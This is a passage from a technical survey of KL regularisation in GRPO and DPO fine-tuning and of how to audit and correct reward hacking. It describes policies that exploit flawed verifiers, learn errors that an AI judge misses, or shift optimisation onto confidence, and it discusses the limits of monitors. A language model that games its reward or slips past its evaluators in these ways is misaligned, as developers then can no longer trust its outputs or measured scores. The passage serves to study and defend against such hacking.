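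The table compares GRPO's pull on a token with the pull that KL(π‖π_ref) requires. A positive number pushes the token's probability down.

| Token's probability relative to the reference | GRPO's pull, 1 − δ | Required pull, −log δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −9 | −2.3 |
| One thousandth | −999 | −6.9 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that when a token has become far more likely than it was under the reference model, GRPO's pull back towards that model can't exceed 1 before it is multiplied by β. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty can therefore offset an advantage of at most 0.04, however much the token's probability has grown. They also point out that when a token has become far less likely, the policy seldom samples it, but the update can be enormous each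 time it does.

GRPO's form, KL(π_ref‖π), also penalises rare exploits less than KL(π‖π_ref) does. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, moving 1% of the probability to the overrated answer gives a divergence of 0.010 nats under GRPO's form, compared with 0.082 under the other. Moving half the probability there gives 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2.

### The policy at which training settles

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the better-scoring one has probability q under the reference model and p under the current policy. In a very large group, its advantage is √((1−p)/p) and the other answer's is −√(p/(1−p)). Neither advantage depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

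Let z = log(p/(1−p)), so that training changes p by changing z. A change in z alters the two answers' log-probabilities at rates of 1 − p and −p. Weighting these by the advantages and by how often each answer occurs gives an upward push on z of √(p(1−p)). The penalty's downward push is β[−q(1−p) + (1−q)p], which simplifies to β(p − q). Training settles when the two are equal:

$$p-q=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\beta}.$$

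Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. Its larger root is the closed form that Vojnovic and Yun publish:

$$p=\frac{1+2\beta^2q+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

With q = 0.1 and β = 1, this gives (1.2 + √1.36)/4, or about 0.59. The standard objective, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref), gives 0.23. If the rewards are 0.01 and 0, GRPO still gives 0.59, but the standard objective gives 0.10 and barely changes the policy. GRPO therefore moves the policy as far for a trivial or mistaken difference in reward as for the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

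Vojnovic and Yun describe dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as replacing β with β times that standard deviation. When two rewards differ by 0.01, their standard deviation is at most 0.005, so a β of 1 acts like a β of 0.005 or less. The closed form also implies that p, the final probability of the better-scoring answer, is at least 1/(1+β²). At β = 1, p is at least half, even if the answer's probability started at one in a million. At β = 0.04, p is more than 99.8%.

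These results describe a policy that has stopped changing, with no clipping. They also treat a whole answer as a single choice and solve each question separately, as if the model could assign any probabilities to the answers. The large-group limit assumes that rare answers appear in the groups. With groups of two, the probability at β = 1 settles at √q, or 0.32 in the example. Real runs usually stop well before the policy settles, so the formula indicates what GRPO favours but does not predict the final model. When a group contains more than two distinct rewards, a small difference between rewards also has less effect alongside larger ones.

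*Abstention as an Action* shows how this insensitivity can defeat a reward that someone has designed with care.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. With λ = 9, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 90%. But once attempts are rare, a group that contains an attempt usually contains just one. Its advantage is then +√(G−1) if it is right and −√(G−1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. So while attempts are rare, training makes them more frequent on any question that the model gets right more than half the time. On questions that it gets right between 50% and 90% of the time, the attempt rate settles at a level proportional to 1/G, so how often the model declines depends on the group size rather than on λ.

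### Restoring the standard objective

One correction multiplies the penalty D by the importance weight π_θ/π_old, which GRPO already applies to the advantages. When π_θ = π_old, the weight is 1 and the penalty's value is unchanged, but the weight's gradient adds D·∇log π_θ to the update. The total coefficient on ∇log π_θ becomes (δ − log δ − 1) + (1 − δ) = −log δ, as it should be for the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref).

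The other correction removes the division by the standard deviation. The table shows the effect of each correction on the two-answer example, with q = 0.1, β = 1 and very large groups.

| Training | Settled p, rewards 1 and 0 | Settled p, rewards 0.01 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Corrected penalty only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No division only | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Both changes | 0.23 | 0.10 |

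Correcting only the penalty leaves GRPO insensitive to the size of the reward difference. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restores most of the standard behaviour, and making both changes restores all of it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later open model, describes large-scale GRPO training with both changes. It says the original penalty gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and the resulting noisy updates build up and degrade the model's answers. The corrected penalty is still computed token by token, so it leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

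### Other estimators

K1 is the estimator −log δ, K2 is ½(log δ)², and K3 is GRPO's D. A developer can differentiate an estimator as part of the loss, as GRPO does, or subtract its value from the reward, as PPO usually does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared K1 and K3 in both positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training both models on mathematics with fresh answers.

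| Estimator and position | Average pull | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | That of KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | That of KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable |

Using the K1 estimator in the reward produced better models than using GRPO's form of the penalty. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference by the divergence or the variety of the models' outputs. They used a method related to GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

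Tang and Munos found little difference between the incorrect and correct gradients when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. But they compared reward at equal KL(π‖π_ref), while Shah and colleagues compared models at equal β, and the same β can allow different amounts of movement under the two gradients. Tang and Munos' main comparison also used weaker penalties (β = 0.001). When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two models started far apart, GRPO's incorrect gradient barely reduced KL(π‖π_ref), while the correct one did reduce it. The choice of estimator therefore probably matters more in runs where the model moves far from where it started.

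*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 has the wrong average value but the right gradient for a single choice. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend either K2 in the loss or K1 in the reward. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), only K2 gave stable training. That work computes probability ratios for whole sequences, which can be far more extreme than single-token ratios, so K3's instability there does not contradict its stability in Shah and colleagues' runs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient, so a developer can log an accurate divergence and still train with the right gradient.

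All these results assume that the answers were sampled from the current policy. When they come from an older policy, each form also needs importance weights, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to derive in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

### Training without the penalty

DAPO and several of the reasoning projects introduced earlier drop the penalty. Shah and colleagues say DAPO does this to let the model explore further and to save the memory needed to run a reference model. They also note that Prime-RL, a training library, seems to have removed its KL loss. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the best penalty strength varies by domain, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none can improve performance.

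Other projects keep the KL penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image generators against a judge with a written rubric. It uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, to limit drift and to stop the outputs from becoming too similar to one another.

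On verifiable tasks, the penalty often lowers measured performance only slightly. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B raised the average score over five benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.0% and made the average answer 2% longer. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave better mathematics scores, and that training a model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs worked best with no penalty.

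The penalty is more helpful in longer or asynchronous runs. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images and text, with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher at most steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The model without the penalty also did worse on general benchmarks throughout, which *APO* attributes to forgetting. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, where the answers came from versions of the model several updates old, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

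A penalty can also keep the policy close to the model that generated the latest answers, rather than to the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used such a penalty when training small models from scratch. Without it, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. This shows that limiting each update can be essential, but not that a model needs to stay near its starting point.

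### Whether to keep it

Dropping the penalty is easiest to justify when the verifier is reliable and the reference model is weak at the task, because the penalty then mainly preserves the reference model's mistakes. At a β of 0.04 or less, GRPO's penalty also does little to limit where training eventually settles, so removing it may make little difference. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that early stopping may replace some of what is lost.

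Most of the evidence for dropping the penalty comes from tasks with checkable answers, where the proxy and J nearly coincide. Such experiments can't show what happens when the reward is wrong. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, which used an imperfect learned reward, training with a well-chosen penalty slightly increased true reward, while training without one greatly reduced it.

The penalty also affects the relative probabilities of answers that a flawed verifier scores equally. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, both GRPO's form of the penalty and the standard one return such answers to the ratio they had under the reference model. In the earlier example, where an accepted error starts out twice as likely as the correct answer, a fully flexible model with a small penalty would therefore settle with about a third of its answers correct, instead of almost none. The penalty stops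 the error's share of accepted answers from growing but cannot reduce it below its starting level, and with a small β this effect may take a long time to appear.

As a compromise, the developer can periodically replace the reference model with the current policy and continue training. ProRL does this with K2 in the loss, and Liu and colleagues credit it with keeping long runs stable without holding back performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, under the standard objective, k rounds at strength β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In its experiments, the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but resets gave significantly higher true reward. The shared optimum cannot explain that gap, so the paper looks for the cause in the path training takes.

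Resets do not limit total drift, though. In the two-answer example at β = 1, GRPO raises the probability of the better-scoring answer from 0.10 to 0.59 in the first round, 0.90 in the second and 0.99 in the third, even if its reward is only 0.01 higher. Developers who reset the reference or drop the penalty therefore still need to measure the distance from the original model. They can estimate it by averaging D over fresh answers, even when D is not in the loss.

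## Checking a run and correcting it

A training log records the policy's outputs, their proxy scores and the resulting changes to the model. If the proxy is the only source of information about quality, checking whether the high scores went to good answers requires evidence from outside the run.

### What training logs cannot show

In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved this for training against a verifier. Suppose a verifier that checks only the final number accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. All 600 may be correct, or 200 of them may rest on a faulty argument that the people training the model would reject. Imagine one run in each case, with the same starting model and the same random choices. At each step, both runs draw the same prompt, generate the same answer and get the same verdict, so they make the same update and start the next step from identical models. Their logs therefore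 match in every reward, gradient and divergence, although the verifier accepted faulty answers in only one of them.

An alarm that uses only the log must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. If the alarm involves chance, it is equally likely to go off whether or not there are accepted errors. A longer log doesn't help, because it only adds verdicts from the same verifier.

Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the log can't be used to identify them. If we divide the accepted answers into correct and wrong in any way and then swap the labels, both labellings fit the log equally well, so the log can't settle whether a particular answer is correct. Automatic corrections that use only the log fail for the same reason. If the swapped labels are the true ones, an update meant to make errors rarer makes correct answers rarer instead.

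A KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and a penalty on the size of the gradient has the same limitation. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the updates under a strong gradient penalty reduced errors without reducing correct answers, and none did when the labels were swapped.

These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every labelling consistent with the verifier, but a monitor may still work on some tasks. A programmer who finds in the log a program that only prints the expected outputs can tell that it is wrong, because the programmer knows what the task requires. Assumptions can also take the place of labels. The renaming test described earlier, for example, assumes that a real rule still works when the trains have new names, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

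The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose log contains preference pairs, probabilities and losses. If annotators favour confident answers but the intended objective does not reward confidence, the log is identical to that of a run in which it does.

### Testing the verifier before training

Some verifier errors can be detected before a run begins. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers by rewriting answers known to be correct. A verifier should accept a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as 0.5 for ½, and reject one that changes it. The method needs no human labels and produced 307,420 verdicts across four verifiers, but it finds only the kinds of error its rewrites cover.

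Sampling answers from the starting model gives more direct evidence about training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 solutions to each of a set of programming tasks and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set of tests. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward. The counts predicted which tasks would reward such solutions during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

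Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions of this kind from one model and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. A failure on a stricter test is therefore a reason to check an answer, not proof that it is wrong. The errors also did little measurable harm. Models trained on the larger set of tests finished only 0.2 points higher on held-out tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded errors was already near its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow. An early audit can show where the reward is wrong, but not whether training will exploit those errors. These runs lasted 400 steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so longer runs or larger models may behave differently.

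### Which answers to sample, and how many

During a run, the auditor should sample fresh answers from each checkpoint, using both training prompts and held-out ones. Answers saved before training are a poor substitute because the model may have since developed habits that those answers don't show.

When training uses a verifier, checking a random sample of accepted answers gives an estimate of how many exploit the verifier. A smaller sample of rejected answers shows whether the verifier also rejects correct ones. DPO has no accepted set, so a judge can instead compare the checkpoint's answers with the reference model's answers to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Searching the highest-scoring or strangest answers is a good way to find an exploit, but estimating how common it is requires a random sample.

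If 30 of 200 accepted answers turn out to be errors, the estimated hacked share is 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many answers. Small changes are hard to confirm, since even a rise from 5% to 10% between two audits of 200 answers each is only 1.9 standard errors.

A run can still contain hacked answers when an audit finds none. If 1% of answers were hacked, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 4.9% of the time. Finding no hacked answers in 300 therefore puts the hacked share below about 1% with 95% confidence.

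These calculations treat the answers as independent, but several answers to one prompt often contain the same mistake. Zhang's 95% interval for the 48% figure above is 36% to 61%, allowing for variation between tasks. Treating the 2,821 solutions as independent would have given a margin of less than 2 points either side. Only about 66 independent answers would give an interval as wide as Zhang's. It is usually better to audit one answer to each of many prompts than many answers to a few.

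Small evaluations can also rank models incorrectly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison in which the ranking changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

### Who judges the answers

The judge must have information that the proxy lacks. For a program, the judge may be a larger test suite. For advice or an essay, it is usually a person with relevant expertise and clear instructions about the intended objective. People who do not see the proxy's score are less likely to defer to it.

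An AI judge can stretch a small labelling budget if people measure its mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) measures how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, separately for each pair of answering model and judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct answers and catches 70% of errors. The hacked share is then

$$q=\frac{\text{share flagged}-0.05}{0.70-0.05}.$$

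If the judge flags 37.5% of the accepted answers, the hacked share q is 50%, so the raw figure is 12.5 points too low. The correction fails if the policy has since learned to write errors that the judge misses. For example, if the judge now catches only 30% of errors and the hacked share is still 50%, it will flag 17.5% of answers, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimate of only 19%. People therefore need to label some answers from every checkpoint, not just the first.

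Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and co-authors that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Checking a run requires both the proxy score and the intended score on the same answers, each with its margin of error, not just the gap between them. The table shows three runs that start from the same model, with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

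| | Accepted | Correct | Gap in points | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 60% | 10 | 14% |
| Run A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 22% |
| Run B | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |
| Run C | 75% | 55% | 20 | 27% |

The gap doubles in every run, but correctness rises in run A, stays level in run B and falls in run C. Run A would also look like a failure if judged by the hacked share alone. Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately, along with the change in the gap since the start. That change distinguishes a proxy that always scored too high from one that the model has begun to exploit during training.

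If the reward has several parts, each part needs its own curve. Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking the parts of the reward and the model's behaviour when this happens. The record should also include the distance from the original model, average answer length, and other traits that the proxy might favour, such as confidence or agreement with the user.

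### Signals that call for a closer look

Full audits take a lot of resources, so measurements that need fewer can help decide when to run one. The table summarises the evidence that four of these measurements are associated with harm.

| Signal | Evidence in DPO | Evidence in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answers doubled in length while win rates levelled off | A length penalty shortened answers, and factual accuracy fell |
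| Distance from the reference model | Win rates rose and then fell as KL(π‖π_ref) grew | Mostly indirect, from other reinforcement-learning methods |
| Disagreement between evaluators | Mostly indirect, from methods that combine several models | Disagreement between test suites predicted which tasks would reward errors |
| Loss of reward under rephrasing | Little direct evidence | Rewording a trained policy's wrong solutions removed 43% of its reward gain |

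None of these measures has a threshold that separates good runs from bad ones. Harm can accompany longer or shorter answers, and longer answers are sometimes better. Distance from the reference model is more useful for ruling out a large change than for detecting harm. By the KL bound given earlier, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference model has a probability of accepted errors within 10 percentage points of its starting value.

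Evaluators that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Rephrasing can also fail to reveal a problem, as the experiments with process reward models showed.

More elaborate monitors examine the model's internals or its reasoning. Moya and colleagues cite one that measures how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the verifier, assuming that a shortcut needs less. Another monitor groups answers by the gradients they produce, and a person then inspects examples from each group. These methods can direct scarce labels to suspicious answers, but deciding which answers are wrong still requires a label or an assumption.

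### Going back, or changing the reward

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the easiest correction. It works when the intended score rose before it fell, as in many DPO runs, but resuming from there with the same proxy will probably cause the same decline. It also does not remove errors that were present at the start, as they were in Zhang's runs.

If an audit finds a specific loophole, changing the reward removes the incentive to use it. For example, replacing the original tests with the larger set removed an 8.4-point inflation in Zhang's measured reward, but the models' ability hardly changed. But the new reward is also a proxy, and it can have faults that the old one kept in check.

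### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. The next table compares the runs at λ = 0 (no penalty) with those at λ = 8.

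| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the model's answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the decline. The experiment does not fully establish how it did so. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the decline to optimisation moving from length to confidence, but shorter answers may also leave the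 model less room to recall facts.

A small calculation shows how optimisation can move in this way. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal under the reference model, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers tend to hedge more. The proxy adds one point per unit of each. Under the shared goal, training shifts each trait's average by its covariance with the proxy, divided by β, so both averages rise by (1 − 0.5)/β = 0.5/β. If the developer removes length from the proxy, length falls by 0.5/β, but the rise in confidence doubles to 1/β even though its weight in the proxy is unchanged.

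This correction looks perfect on a fixed audit set, because the weight on length is zero and no other weight has changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They construct four cases that have identical audit data and differ only in the reference model. Removing the bias succeeds in one case, has an unwanted side effect in another, shifts optimisation to another bias in a third, and lowers true reward by overcorrecting in the fourth. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using any score computed from the audit data, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in it.

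The result also applies to DPO, because a DPO model's implicit reward can rely on several correlated traits in the same way. The length correction for DPO described earlier is an example of changing a single trait. Lamparth and colleagues ran their training experiment only with GRPO, so for DPO, the evidence that substitution does harm is weaker than the evidence that audit data alone could not rule out substitution.

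They also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting optimisation elsewhere. When they retested one length correction by choosing the best of several sampled answers, the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but accuracy on school mathematics dropped 3.6 points with one of the five reward models.

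The remedy is to test the corrected reward on answers it helped select or on answers from a model it helped train. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference models and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. Even then, a good result applies only to the traits measured.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by taking the average or the minimum. This protects against mistakes that only one model makes. Suppose three models score a sound answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and an exploit 3.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The first model alone would rank the exploit higher, but the sound answer scores higher on both the average and the minimum.

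If all three models were trained on preferences from annotators who liked long answers, they might score a long, empty answer 2.6, 2.5 and 2.7. That answer would then beat the sound one under either rule, and adding more models trained on the same preferences would not help. Taking the minimum can also penalise a good but unusual answer if one model scores it too low.

Moya and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that are consistent with this. Coste and co-authors found that ensembles help reduce over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and co-authors found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. An ensemble is therefore most useful when its members differ in their training data or starting models, not just in their random seeds.

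### Training on audit labels

Audit labels can also be used to correct the update itself. The obvious method is to lower the probability of the errors that auditors find, but this can also make correct answers less likely, because they share parameters with those errors. Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, which is designed to avoid this. Each round has four steps.

1. The policy writes answers, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm estimates g, the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts an answer.
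2. Auditors check each accepted answer with probability ρ. The algorithm estimates h, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, and gives each error found a weight of 1/ρ to stand for those that nobody checked.
3. The algorithm removes the part of h that points along g:

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

4. It makes the usual update and subtracts a multiple λ of h_⊥.

Because h_⊥ is orthogonal to g, subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance grows for a small step. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors moves to correct answers.

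Suppose the probability of a correct answer has gradient (2, −1) and the probability of an accepted error has gradient (1, 1). Then g is (3, 0) and h_⊥ is (0, 1). The table gives the rates of change with λ = 4.

| Update direction | Correct answers | Accepted errors | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| g − 4h, without projection | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| g − 4h_⊥, with projection | +10 | −1 | +9 |

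The unprojected correction removes errors faster but slows the growth of correct answers. The projected correction raises correct answers more but reduces errors only slightly, and with a smaller λ it might not reduce them at all, because it has to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. The formal guarantee also requires audits that cover every accepted error, although partial audits can work if the errors they find resemble the rest.

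Moya and colleagues tested both corrections on the digit-replacement task described earlier. The results are averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
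| Unprojected correction | One quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | One quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, the projected correction needed about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Most of the benefit came from the labels rather than the projection, since the unprojected correction finished at least as high in every comparison. But projection sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85% with projection and 66% without it. These results are a best case because the task had a single, easily recognised exploit and the labels were perfectly accurate.

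### Spending a limited audit budget

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach on programming and arithmetic tasks, using models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They kept GRPO's update as it was and changed the reward for each error that an audit caught. At the start of these runs, about a quarter of the answers exploited the verifier.

The replacement reward determines whether training discourages an error or only stops reinforcing it. In the programming task, an accepted answer earned 3.5 and a well-formed rejected one 0.5. In a group of four with one wrong answer that was accepted and three well-formed answers that were rejected, the wrong answer's advantage is +1.73. Reducing its reward to 0.5 makes all four rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the group no longer reinforces the error. Reducing it to −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is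 above it, gives the error an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages it.

The choice of answers to audit also matters. A wrong answer that passes gets its largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass, so Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. On the programming task, with a budget of about a third of the accepted answers, this order brought exploitation close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order with the same penalty left exploitation at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many labels. Giving caught errors the ordinary reward for failure removed the benefit of auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers first.

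Weighting caught errors by 1/ρ, as projected audit correction does, worked less well when Li and colleagues applied it to GRPO's rewards. On the arithmetic task, it gave a caught error a reward of −5.94. A reward that low pulls down the group mean, so every other answer looks better than average, including uncaught errors. The weighting reduced exploitation, but held-out accuracy finished 6 to 12 points lower than when auditing the groups with the fewest accepted answers. Auditing everything came within about two points of auditing just those groups, which needed 28% as many labels.

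Before resuming a run, a developer can check such a plan by auditing one batch in full and adding up the advantages the plan would give to accepted errors. A negative total means the next update should discourage these errors overall. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this total at the start correctly predicted whether exploitation would subside. The size of the total was less informative, since a rule that produced a more negative total trained a worse model.

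For DPO, audit labels can be used to form new preference pairs, in which an answer that passed the audit is preferred to one that failed. The correction is then part of the training data, so the problems with coverage and falling likelihoods still apply.

Once audit labels influence training, they become part of the proxy, and the policy can learn to exploit whatever the auditors overlook. To check whether the correction worked, a developer therefore needs separate prompts and judgements that are never used in training, ideally with different judges.
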